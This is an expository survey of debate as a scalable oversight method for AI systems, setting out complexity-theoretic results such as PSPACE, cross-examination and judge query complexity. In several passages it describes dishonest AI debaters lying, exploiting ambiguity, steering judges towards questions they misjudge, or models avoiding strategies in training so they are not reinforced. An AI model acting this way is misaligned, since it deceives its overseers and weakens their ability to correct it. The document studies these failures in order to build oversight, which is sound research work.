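# Debate as a scalable oversight protocol: complexity-theoretic results and open questions

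## Debate protocols and what their theorems claim

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person, or a program standing in for one, decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and connected it to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. Researchers have since proved theorems about which questions a weak judge can settle by listening to a debate, and what resources the judge and debaters need.

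Debate is meant to address a weakness in ordinary training. Developers train many AI systems by asking people to rate outputs and rewarding the system for high ratings, which works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but it is too expensive to have experts read a whole contract closely to produce one training example. Sometimes even a close reading would fail. An AI system doing social science might calculate hundreds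 of statistics about different subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and the paper would still look respectable.

### A debate about a pull request

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible debate about software. One AI system, Alice, has written a large pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program that someone normally reviews before they go in. A second system, Bob, looks for faults. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is correct. Bob picks one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and claims that the library function does not behave as Alice described. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from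 the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number, and whichever debater was right about it wins.

The judge has read almost none of the code. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as an enormous tree of points, counterpoints and replies. Justifying the correct answer may require the whole tree, but a debate follows a single path down it. That path is good evidence about the tree only if both debaters choose it well. If the pull request has a bug in one function and Bob attacks another, Alice wins with broken code. The theorems therefore have to specify what Bob must be able to find, how long he may search, and what tricks Alice may use in the meantime.

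### Problems, proofs and oracles

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no problems. One encodes each input as a string of zeros and ones, and the problem is the set of strings for which the answer is yes. This set is called a *language*, usually written *L*. "Is this number prime?" corresponds to the set of all primes written in binary, and "Is this pull request correct?" would correspond to the set of all correct pull requests, if that set could be specified.

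An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". For an input of length 100, *n*² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false in a way that makes the formula true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses SAT to explain how a weak judge can check a strong solver. Finding a setting that works may take a very long search, but anyone who is given one can check it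 by plugging it into the formula. The judge can therefore supervise a much more capable solver, at least when the answer is yes, though a no answer may have no short proof.

PSPACE, which is larger again, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. An algorithm can run for an exponential number of steps by reusing the same memory, so PSPACE includes tasks such as finding perfect play in a long board game. The field's founding theorem is that debaters with unlimited computing power can enable a polynomial-time judge to settle every problem in PSPACE.

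Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that the three classes differ. If P equals PSPACE, the judge could in principle do without the debaters. P versus NP and P versus PSPACE both remain open after the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a restricted form of SAT needs exponential time. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, called the refutation an important step towards resolving P versus NP.

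The definitions so far do not include human judgment. Nobody has a program that can decide whether a contract clause is fair or whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Complexity theorists handle such questions by adding an *oracle*, a function 𝒪 that takes a question, written as a string of bits, and returns a 0 or a 1 in a single step. An algorithm can query the oracle but cannot inspect how it reaches its answers. In debate theory the oracle represents human judgment, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let it cover search results, camera readings and other outside information. They imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the literature on caffeine and learning by following a written plan. The plan corresponds to the algorithm, and each decision it requires about whether a study is flawed is a query to the oracle.

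Both debaters and the judge may query the oracle. In practice, when Alice or Bob makes a query, the model predicts what a person would say, based on its training, whereas the judge's queries have to be answered by an actual person. The theorems count the judge's queries separately because only they take human time. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Whether people resemble a fixed function from questions to answers is a separate, contested question.

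### Completeness and soundness

Formally, a debate consists of a set of rules, a strategy for Alice, a strategy for Bob, and a judge. A strategy is a function that takes the question and the messages so far and returns the next message. The judge applies the rules to the exchange and announces a winner, or in some protocols awards a score. The game is zero-sum, meaning that Bob loses whatever Alice gains. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this definition to language models, the rules might be a set of prompts plus the software around them, and the available strategies might be all the models of a given design and size.

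Suppose Alice claims that the answer to question *x* is yes. A debate theorem then normally has two halves.

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins against every Bob that the theorem allows.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, an honest Bob wins against every Alice that the theorem allows.

If the rules involve chance, "wins" means "wins with at least a certain probability". Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false claim with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. One of their protocols has *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. This gap is enough because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, which is right about 98 times in 100 after 101 independent runs.

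Soundness here depends on Bob being honest. In a classical interactive proof, the verifier has to catch a single prover's false claims alone, whereas the judge in a debate relies on Bob's help and loses the guarantee if Bob is lying too. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, regard this as a strong assumption, since oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the available models is trustworthy. Defenders of debate reply that the zero-sum reward should make Bob honest, because Bob earns points by exposing Alice and training should therefore push Bob towards exposing real errors. That is a reasonable hope about training, but the definitions of completeness and soundness above do not cover training.

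### Five choices behind every theorem

Two theorems can both establish "completeness and soundness" and still differ enormously in what they guarantee. Most of the differences come from five choices.

1. How much computing power does the honest debater need? Irving and colleagues set no limit, so their honest Bob can find any hidden mistake however long the search takes. The doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the honest debater to polynomial time. A third option is to measure effort relatively, by asking that Bob need only somewhat more computation than the particular Alice on the other side.

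2. How much power does the dishonest debater have? The more a theorem allows here, the stronger it is. In doubly-efficient debate the honest side wins in polynomial time even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Other results protect only against liars who are themselves limited. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove guarantees of both types for protocols with a single prover, under the names statistical soundness (against unlimited cheaters) and computational soundness (against polynomial-time ones). *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines soundness in the second, weaker way.

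3. What does the judge have to spend? Running time and questions to people are separate budgets, and a judge can be quick on its own account while sending a great many questions to human raters. The 2018 theorem requires only that the judge run in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count something else again, the number of bits that the judge reads.

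4. Does the guarantee hold for each question or on average? A worst-case theorem covers every input separately. An average-case theorem fixes a probability distribution over questions and bounds the share that go wrong.

5. What kind of equilibrium does the theorem establish? An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the most demanding version honesty is a *dominant* strategy, meaning that it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. In a *Stackelberg* equilibrium Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then picks a reply, so the Bob who beats one dishonest Alice may be useless against the next.

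As an example of the fourth choice, a company might use debate to check 10,000 pull requests. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate gives an average-case guarantee. Under its conditions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε on questions from a fixed distribution. If ε is 0.002, the company can expect fewer than 100 wrong answers, but the theorem doesn't limit which ones are wrong. If one change in a hundred touches the code that handles passwords, Alice could be wrong about nearly all of those and right about everything else without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also no longer applies if next year's pull requests come from a different distribution.

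If the guarantee is worst-case and everything else stays the same, an honest Bob can win against a false claim about any single pull request, including the password changes. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this type for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, although they also strengthen the equilibrium. A bound on the average may be enough in the setting Buhl and colleagues build their argument around, where a few mistakes can do only limited damage, but it is clearly not enough for password code.

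### Theorems, open problems and assumptions

Papers on debate contain three sorts of statement, and the evidence that would settle one sort is often useless for another.

A *theorem* follows from its definitions and hypotheses. Anyone with the training can check the proof, and occasionally a computer can too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of their main result for randomly varying human answers in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. Even published proofs need checking. The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun traced to a faulty definition and repaired.

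A *well-posed open problem* is an unsolved question precise enough for a proof or a counterexample to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several, including whether debate can still verify computations when the oracle gives arbitrary wrong answers on a randomly selected subset of queries. This question becomes well-posed once someone fixes the size of the subset and the class of computations.

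A *modelling assumption* links the mathematics to actual people and AI systems, and no proof can establish it. Suppose someone solves the problem about random errors and shows that debate tolerates wrong answers on a random 1% of questions. Only experiments with people could then show whether human errors are random in this way. Raters might all misjudge the same persuasive-sounding questions, and a dishonest debater could learn to steer towards them.

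Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They describe their complexity results as "analogies only". Later work has added further assumptions. Buhl and colleagues require human answers that reliably reward the truth on the questions that come up, and evidence that models do not avoid profitable strategies during training to keep those strategies from being reinforced. Lechner and colleagues point out that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates theorems showing that correct judging is feasible from the further assumptions about training and deployment that connect winning debates with being honest.

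Claims can move between these three categories. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau describes a research programme that tries to turn each assumption behind a safety argument into either a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation. The definition of doubly-efficient debate partly does the first of these for the central claim of 2018. It requires that the honest side be able to win with limited computation against a liar with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that protocols meeting this definition exist for a large class of problems. Applying the result still requires assuming that the models can write out their reasoning in a form that a person, given enough time, could have checked from beginning to end.

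## Debaters with unlimited computing power and the class PSPACE

In the debates of the 2018 theorem, Alice and Bob take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, and everyone sees every message, each of polynomial length. If these computationally unlimited debaters play perfectly, their polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues' proof that debate reaches all of PSPACE is only two sentences long because it relies on a textbook. Complexity theorists had known the result for almost forty years under the name of alternation.

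In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied machines that alternate between requiring some choice to work and requiring every choice to work. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes their model as an argument between two players with unlimited computing power before a polynomial-time referee. Debate has the same structure, with the added hope that a person can serve as the referee.

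### A formula read as a game

The easiest way into the proof is a quantified formula, which is a logical formula with "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable. Here is a small one, whose variables can be 0 (false) or 1 (true):

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y differs from z)

Alice claims that the formula is true and sets the ∃ variables. Bob claims that it is false and sets the ∀ variables. They move in the order the variables appear, and then the judge plugs in the three values.

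1. Alice sets x. If Alice chose 0, Bob would answer y = 0, and "x or y" would fail whatever happened next. So Alice sets x = 1.
2. Bob sets y. The first condition already holds, so Bob can only hope to cause trouble with the second.
3. Alice sets z to the opposite of y, and both conditions hold.

Alice wins against either choice of y by setting x = 1 and then z = not y, so the formula is true. Her choice of z must depend on y. If she had to set z before Bob set y, Bob would copy z and win, so the formula with its quantifiers in the order ∃x ∃z ∀y is false. By the meaning of the quantifiers, any quantified formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win.

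### From a computation to a debate

Most problems in PSPACE aren't stated as formulas, so the proof has to turn an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a game of this kind. It does this by repeatedly halving the computation.

Suppose an algorithm's complete state, including its place in the program, fits into *S* bits, so it has at most 2^*S* possible states. An algorithm that stops never repeats a state, so it stops within 2^*S* steps. If it stops earlier, we treat it as staying in its final state until step 2^*S*. The debate begins with Alice claiming that the algorithm answers yes.

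1. Alice writes down the state at the end and the state halfway through.
2. Bob picks the half of the computation that he disputes.
3. Alice writes down the state halfway through that half, and Bob picks again.
4. After *S* rounds only a single step is left. The judge checks whether it follows the algorithm's rules.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can write down the real states, and both halves are correct in every round. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error whatever midpoint she invents, and a perfect Bob always picks a bad half, so Alice ends up defending a single wrong step. The whole debate takes about *S* messages of *S* bits each, in line with the *S*² bound in the lecture notes *Alternating Turing machines* (2022). For an algorithm with 1,000 bits of memory, the debate takes about a million bits, while the computation may run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

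Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says that four lie below 8 and three lie from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper range. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the upper range, where the only prime is 13. Alice now claims one prime in {12, 13} and one in {14, 15}. Bob disputes the last pair, Alice says that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5. The judge has only had to check Alice's sums and test one number. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, Bob needs 200 challenges, whereas the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

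### From a debate back to limited memory

The other half of the theorem is that a debate of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, whatever its rules, because an algorithm can work out who wins by trying every possible transcript and reusing its memory. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give this argument in a footnote in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019.

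In the formula above, the algorithm begins with x = 0 and y = 0 and finds that Alice loses with either value of z. Bob therefore has a winning reply to x = 0, and the algorithm can erase everything about that branch except this result. It then tries x = 1 and finds that Alice can win with z = 1 if y = 0 and with z = 0 if y = 1, so she wins the game. The algorithm went through five complete transcripts but stored only one at a time, along with a record of which options it had already tried. A debate of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, but the same search needs only a few thousand bits of memory plus whatever the judge uses.

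### What a winning move costs

The search takes exponential time, and the debaters cannot expect to do much better in general. Finding winning moves is as hard as deciding who wins, up to a polynomial factor.

A program that quickly finds a winning move for either side, whenever one exists, can also decide whether a formula with *n* variables is true by playing both Alice and Bob. One of the two has a winning strategy from the start, and the program never makes a move that loses it. After *n* moves, the judge's verdict therefore shows whether the formula is true. On the small example, the program would set x = 1, pick any value for y, set z to the opposite of y, and so find that the formula is true. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a quantified formula in polynomial time, so if the program ran in polynomial time, P would equal PSPACE. In the other direction, anyone who can quickly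 decide whether formulas are true can find a winning move by trying each option and checking whether the player would still win on the remaining formula.

The same argument applies to any debate protocol without chance moves or outside help. If honest Alice, honest Bob and the judge all run in polynomial time, a single polynomial-time algorithm can simulate all three and output the answer, so the problem is in P. Efficient debaters can still save the judge a great deal of work, which is the aim of doubly-efficient debate, but they can't help the judge solve the hardest problems in PSPACE unless P equals PSPACE.

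### Shorter debates

Irving and colleagues arrange the possibilities by the number of messages that the judge hears.

| Messages before the verdict | The answer is yes if... | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge accepts the question directly | P |
| One, from Alice | Alice has a message that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | Alice has a message that no reply from Bob defeats | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n*, taking turns | Alice can force a win in *n* moves | ΣₙP |
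| Polynomially many | Alice can force a win | PSPACE |

The classes written with Σ make up the *polynomial hierarchy*. A typical question that two messages can settle is whether a given formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice writes down the shorter formula, Bob replies with a setting of the variables on which he claims the two disagree, and the judge evaluates both formulas on that setting. A single message from Alice may not be enough, since checking that two formulas agree everywhere could require trying every setting.

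Irving and colleagues match the top rows with familiar kinds of training. With no messages, the AI system learns to imitate the judge's answers, and with one it learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly. They use a debate about where to go on holiday to show why further messages might matter. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stops after two messages chooses Bali, one who stops after three chooses Alaska, and one who hears all four chooses Bali again.

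### Private questions

In all these debates, each side hears what the other has said. The judge can sometimes do more by questioning the debaters separately. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published the main results on such games in 1997, and *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) states them precisely. With one round of private questions and answers, a polynomial-time judge with random coins can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the class becomes EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

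So one private round can replace a long public debate. However, Feige and Kilian rely on algebraic methods that need an explicit description of the computation, which makes them poorly suited to treating human judgment as an oracle. Later papers apply competing provers to well-defined tasks. Kol and Raz consider a customer who hires two cloud companies, only one of them reliable, to run the same computation. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) give a learner two competing provers, one of them honest, to help assess a model whose workings the learner cannot see.

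The debaters' memory also affects which problems the judge can settle. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies players who may have to answer without remembering the earlier rounds. If Alice forgets them and Bob doesn't, the judge can settle exactly the problems in NEXP, which are those whose yes answers have a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXP contains both PSPACE and EXP. Alice's forgetfulness helps the judge because she can't adjust a lie to fit what she has already said.

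### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues arrived at a similar idea from experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning after they had seen the attack. In one example from *Writeup*, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but Alice has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. Whichever error Bob attacks, Alice can claim she meant "between" in the other sense.

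Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, from the moment she made the claim, whether "between" includes 5. The copy has not seen the attack, so it doesn't know which answer will help Alice. Alice therefore has to settle on a meaning in advance, and then Bob knows where the error is.

Ambiguity also explains why ordinary debate stops at PSPACE. The halving protocol requires Alice to write down the algorithm's state, and if the state is exponentially long, the judge has no time to read it. A short description might fit exponentially many different states, and Alice could choose among them later. With cross-examination Alice can commit to something too long to write down. In simplified form, a debate about a problem in NEXP works like this:

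1. Alice settles on an exponentially long table that contains a proof and every step of checking it. Nobody writes the table out.
2. Bob names an entry that breaks the rules, meaning that it doesn't follow from the few other entries on which it depends. The table is enormous, but the address of one entry is short.
3. Alice states the values of those entries. If they break the rules, Bob wins.
4. If they obey the rules, Bob can put a question about any of them to a copy of Alice from before the debate. Bob wins by exposing a contradiction and otherwise loses.

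If the answer is yes, Alice can use a correct table and never contradict a copy. If the answer is no, every possible table has a fault, so Alice must either admit the fault or change an entry and be contradicted by a copy. Alice's copies might answer at random to avoid committing to an entry. Barnes and colleagues therefore treat the copy's more frequent answer as the real entry and let Bob repeat the question until the copy gives that answer.

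Reaching the larger class requires extra assumptions. Someone must be able to copy Alice and hide the rest of the debate from the copies. This is plausible for software, but for people Barnes and colleagues could only suggest substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room. Bob must also know how Alice's copies would answer, an assumption Barnes and colleagues justify by making the two debaters copies of each other. Finally, an honest Alice must be able to answer questions about any entry in an exponentially long table, so the debaters need even more computing power than before.

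Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Each player has to be predictable to a teammate but not to opponents who think the same way. The lack of an equilibrium would be a bad sign for training debaters until they settle into honest play, even if Bob has a winning reply to every lie.

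In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" in a second sense, for a transcript check in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob identifies a wrong one. This check doesn't require copies of either debater. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether one can add the questioning of copies to prover-estimator debate without losing that protocol's advantages.

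### How much the PSPACE theorem supports

People usually take the theorem to mean that a weak judge can supervise far more capable debaters, which is correct if the debaters are perfect. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and it refutes the objection that a short argument before a weak judge can never settle a question with an exponentially large tree of reasons behind it. Irving and colleagues conclude only that, in theory, the limit could lie in the models and their training rather than in the supervision. They don't expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE.

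The fact that debate captures PSPACE is weaker evidence for having two debaters than it seems. Feigenbaum describes games in which Bob only tosses coins and sends the results to Alice, and these also capture exactly PSPACE. A Bob who chooses his moves strategically has an advantage over one who tosses coins only when human judgment is modeled as a black box.

The theorem also lets the designer choose a new judge for each problem. That judge follows its program without error and may take any polynomial amount of time. For example, a judge that needs *n*³ steps to read *n* characters would take a trillion steps on a 10,000-character contract. A person's abilities are fixed, so the result applies to human judges only if they can reliably judge the statements at the bottom of the tree.

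The PSPACE result also assumes optimal play, and one mistake can let a false claim win. If Alice always keeps the whole error in one of the two ranges during the 200 rounds of prime counting, a Bob who picks the right range 99% of the time will get all 200 choices right in only about 13% of debates. After one wrong choice, Alice is defending a true count and can be honest for the rest of the game. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they admit that this hope "is far from a solid argument".

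"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used tree search to approximate optimal play. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one of them lying, each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. Debate clearly helped, but the honest player could still lose despite strong play because the judge could be fooled.

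Randomness causes a different problem. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is absurd, as in a run of a thousand heads where no single toss is suspicious. The theorem still holds, because we can fix all the random numbers as part of the question. However, Irving and colleagues think that practical debaters probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, and they leave finding a more natural protocol as an open problem.

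The most serious gap concerns debates in which both sides have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that the theory of unlimited debaters leaves open whether the dishonest side then has the advantage. The counting game shows how it could. A lying Alice can make up a total and split it with one subtraction per round, while Bob needs the true counts to be sure of picking the range that contains the error. If Alice is honest, she needs the true counts, while a lying Bob can pick any range. In both roles, the honest debater has to do the long calculation and the dishonest one needs almost no computation. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that neither is stronger, but this doesn't help when the honest debater has the harder task. If both can do the subtraction but neither can do the count,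 the theorem gives no reason to expect the honest debater to win.

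## How much of a debate the judge must read

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge any polynomial amount of time, which for a person could mean years of reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *debate query complexity* (DQC) to measure how little the judge can read and still get the answer right.

Alice and Bob debate the value of a yes-or-no function *f* on an *n*-bit input *x*. Both see *x*, have unlimited computing power, and take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, one at a time, and can choose each based on those already read. The protocol works if the debater on the correct side can always force the correct verdict. DQC(*f*) is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the worst case, in any working protocol. It doesn't limit the transcript's length or the judge's computation time.

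### Checking one gate

The main tool is the transcript check, which works on *circuits*. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. For example, an exclusive-or gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. A chain of *n* − 1 such gates computes the parity of *x*, which is whether *x* contains an odd number of 1s, by tracking whether the count so far is odd. Suppose Alice claims that *x* contains an odd number of 1s.

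1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate.
3. The judge reads that number, the value Alice gave for the gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs. Each of these inputs is either another gate's output or a bit of *x*.
4. Bob wins if the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he picked the final gate and Alice gave its value as 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

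If Alice is right, she writes the true values and every gate passes. If she is wrong, the true final value is 0. If she writes 0, Bob can point to the final gate. If she writes 1, some gate must have a false value. The first such gate has correct inputs, so its value can't follow from them, and Bob names that gate.

With the input 1010, which has two 1s, the true tallies are 1, 0, 0. Alice might write 1, 1, 1. Bob names the second gate, whose inputs are both 1, so its output should be 0. The judge reads two bits of Bob's message plus the gate's two inputs and its output. That makes five bits, one more than the whole input, but the number grows slowly as the input gets longer. If the input has 2²⁰ bits, about a million, a gate number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23.

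The same protocol works for any circuit, so if we ignore rounding,

DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3,

where the size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling the circuit costs the judge one more bit. The debaters don't need unlimited power for this bound, since Alice only has to evaluate the circuit once and Bob only has to repeat her calculation.

### Following one path

In a second protocol, the amount the judge must read depends on the circuit's *depth*, the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The protocol adapts a game invented by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson, in which two cooperating players hold different inputs, one with *f* = 0 and the other with *f* = 1, and have to find a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest circuit of AND and OR gates that computes *f*.

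In the debate version, Alice and Bob share one input *x* and start at the circuit's output gate, which Alice says is 1. At an OR gate, Alice points to one of its inputs that she says is 1, and at an AND gate, Bob points to one that he says is 0. They continue until they reach a bit of *x*, and Alice wins if it is 1. The judge reads the whole path and this last bit, so DQC(*f*) ≤ depth + 1.

For some shallow circuits, the judge reads fewer bits with the path protocol than with the transcript check. If the question is whether any of 2²⁰ bits is a 1, a tree of OR gates has 20 layers, and the judge reads 21 bits instead of 23. In effect, Alice gives the address of a 1. For parity, each exclusive-or takes two layers of AND and OR gates, so the judge reads 41 bits. On a long, thin circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers, the judge would read 1,001 bits with the path protocol, compared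 with 23 for the transcript check.

### Letting the debaters do the judge's work

The transcript check can also replace most of the judge's reading. Suppose Alice and Bob have held a debate that a polynomial-time judge would normally read in full. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would perform on the transcript, Bob names one step, and a new judge checks only that step. If the original judge's calculation takes 2³⁰ gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

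Repeating the trick doesn't help, because the new judge must be able to look at any gate Bob might name. A circuit for the new judge is therefore no smaller than the old circuit, and a second transcript check only adds work.

For a problem in PSPACE, a circuit for the original polynomial-time judge has at most about *n*ᶜ gates for some constant *c*, so the new judge reads about *c* log *n* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions for which O(log *n*) bits (at most a constant times log *n*) are enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

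The "/poly" means that the algorithm receives an *advice* string of polynomial length, which depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The advice need not be computable. Suppose the answer for every input of length *n* is yes exactly when the *n*th program on some list halts. No algorithm can solve this problem for all *n*, but one bit of advice per length is enough to solve it. DQC needs the larger class because it allows a different protocol for every input length and doesn't require a single program to produce them all.

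For the other direction of the proof, suppose the judge reads *a* log *n* bits. Across all possible debates, it can then read at most *n*ᵃ different positions. We can drop any round that the judge never reads, because the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary message from the opponent in that round and continue as if it had been sent. This leaves a polynomial-length debate. A table of where the judge looks next after each possible sequence of bits also has polynomial size, so it can serve as the advice. The search from the PSPACE theorem can then find the winner with polynomial memory.

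Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that with a million input bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". The theorem doesn't support this, because the constant *c* depends on the problem. If the original judge needs *n*³ gates, for example, the new one reads 63 bits. Outside PSPACE/poly, the judge may have to read far more. There are roughly 2^(ℓ·2^ℓ) different judges that read ℓ bits but 2^(2ⁿ) functions of *n* bits, so for almost all functions the judge must read at least about *n* − log *n* bits, nearly as many as the input contains.

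### The least a judge can read

The first bit the judge opens is at a fixed place, the second is at one of at most two places, the third is at one of at most four, and so on. A judge that opens ℓ bits can therefore reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If *f* depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, because the verdict can't depend on a bit that the judge never opens, so DQC(*f*) is greater than log *n*. With 2²⁰ input bits, the judge must open at least 21, so the path protocol is optimal for finding a 1. For parity, the minimum number of bits is between 21 and 23.

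Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log *n* − 3 bits, or 17 in this case. For parity, flipping any bit *i* of an input changes the answer. If Alice argues as she honestly would on the odd input and Bob argues as he honestly would on the even one, the same transcript could occur with either input, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading bit *i*. A judge who follows a fixed rule and reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits per debate can reach fewer than an eighth of the input bits across all possible debates. For at least seven-eighths of the choices of *i*, this judge gives the same verdict on both inputs and must be wrong on one. The average error rate is therefore at least 7/16, and tossing coins to choose among such rules can't bring it lower.

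Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes an older proof by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which a coin-tossing judge inspects only a constant number of bits, however long the debate. This doesn't contradict the limit above, because the constant covers only bits of the debate, and the judge can also read the whole input. The result is more relevant to a short question that needs a long argument than to a long pull request.

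Such debates also look nothing like an ordinary argument. In Drucker's version, the debaters use a redundant code that lets Bob keep the transcript very different from any that would justify a win for Alice when her claim is false. Alice then adds a specially encoded proof that she won, and a few random spot checks have a reasonable chance of exposing a false proof. A single bit of such a code has no meaning on its own, so a person couldn't interpret it the way they could a single gate.

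### The circuit lower-bound barrier

In February 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their paper, even a slightly better lower bound would have been a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Suppose someone proved that DQC(*f*) ≥ log *n* + 6 for an explicit function, meaning a particular function in a class such as P or NP. Combining this with the bound from the transcript check gives

log *n* + 6 ≤ log(size) + 3,

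so every circuit for *f* would need at least 8*n* gates.

Nobody had then proved a circuit lower bound that large for any explicit function. *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021) notes that almost every function needs around 2ⁿ/*n* gates, by a counting argument, but that nobody had found an explicit one that needs even 10*n*. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) reports that the best lower bounds were about 5*n* for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and 3.1*n* for circuits that may use any two-input gate. The best method was gate elimination, which fixes some of the inputs and counts the gates that become unnecessary. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) cites a proof that one formal version of this method cannot prove a bound above 5*n*.

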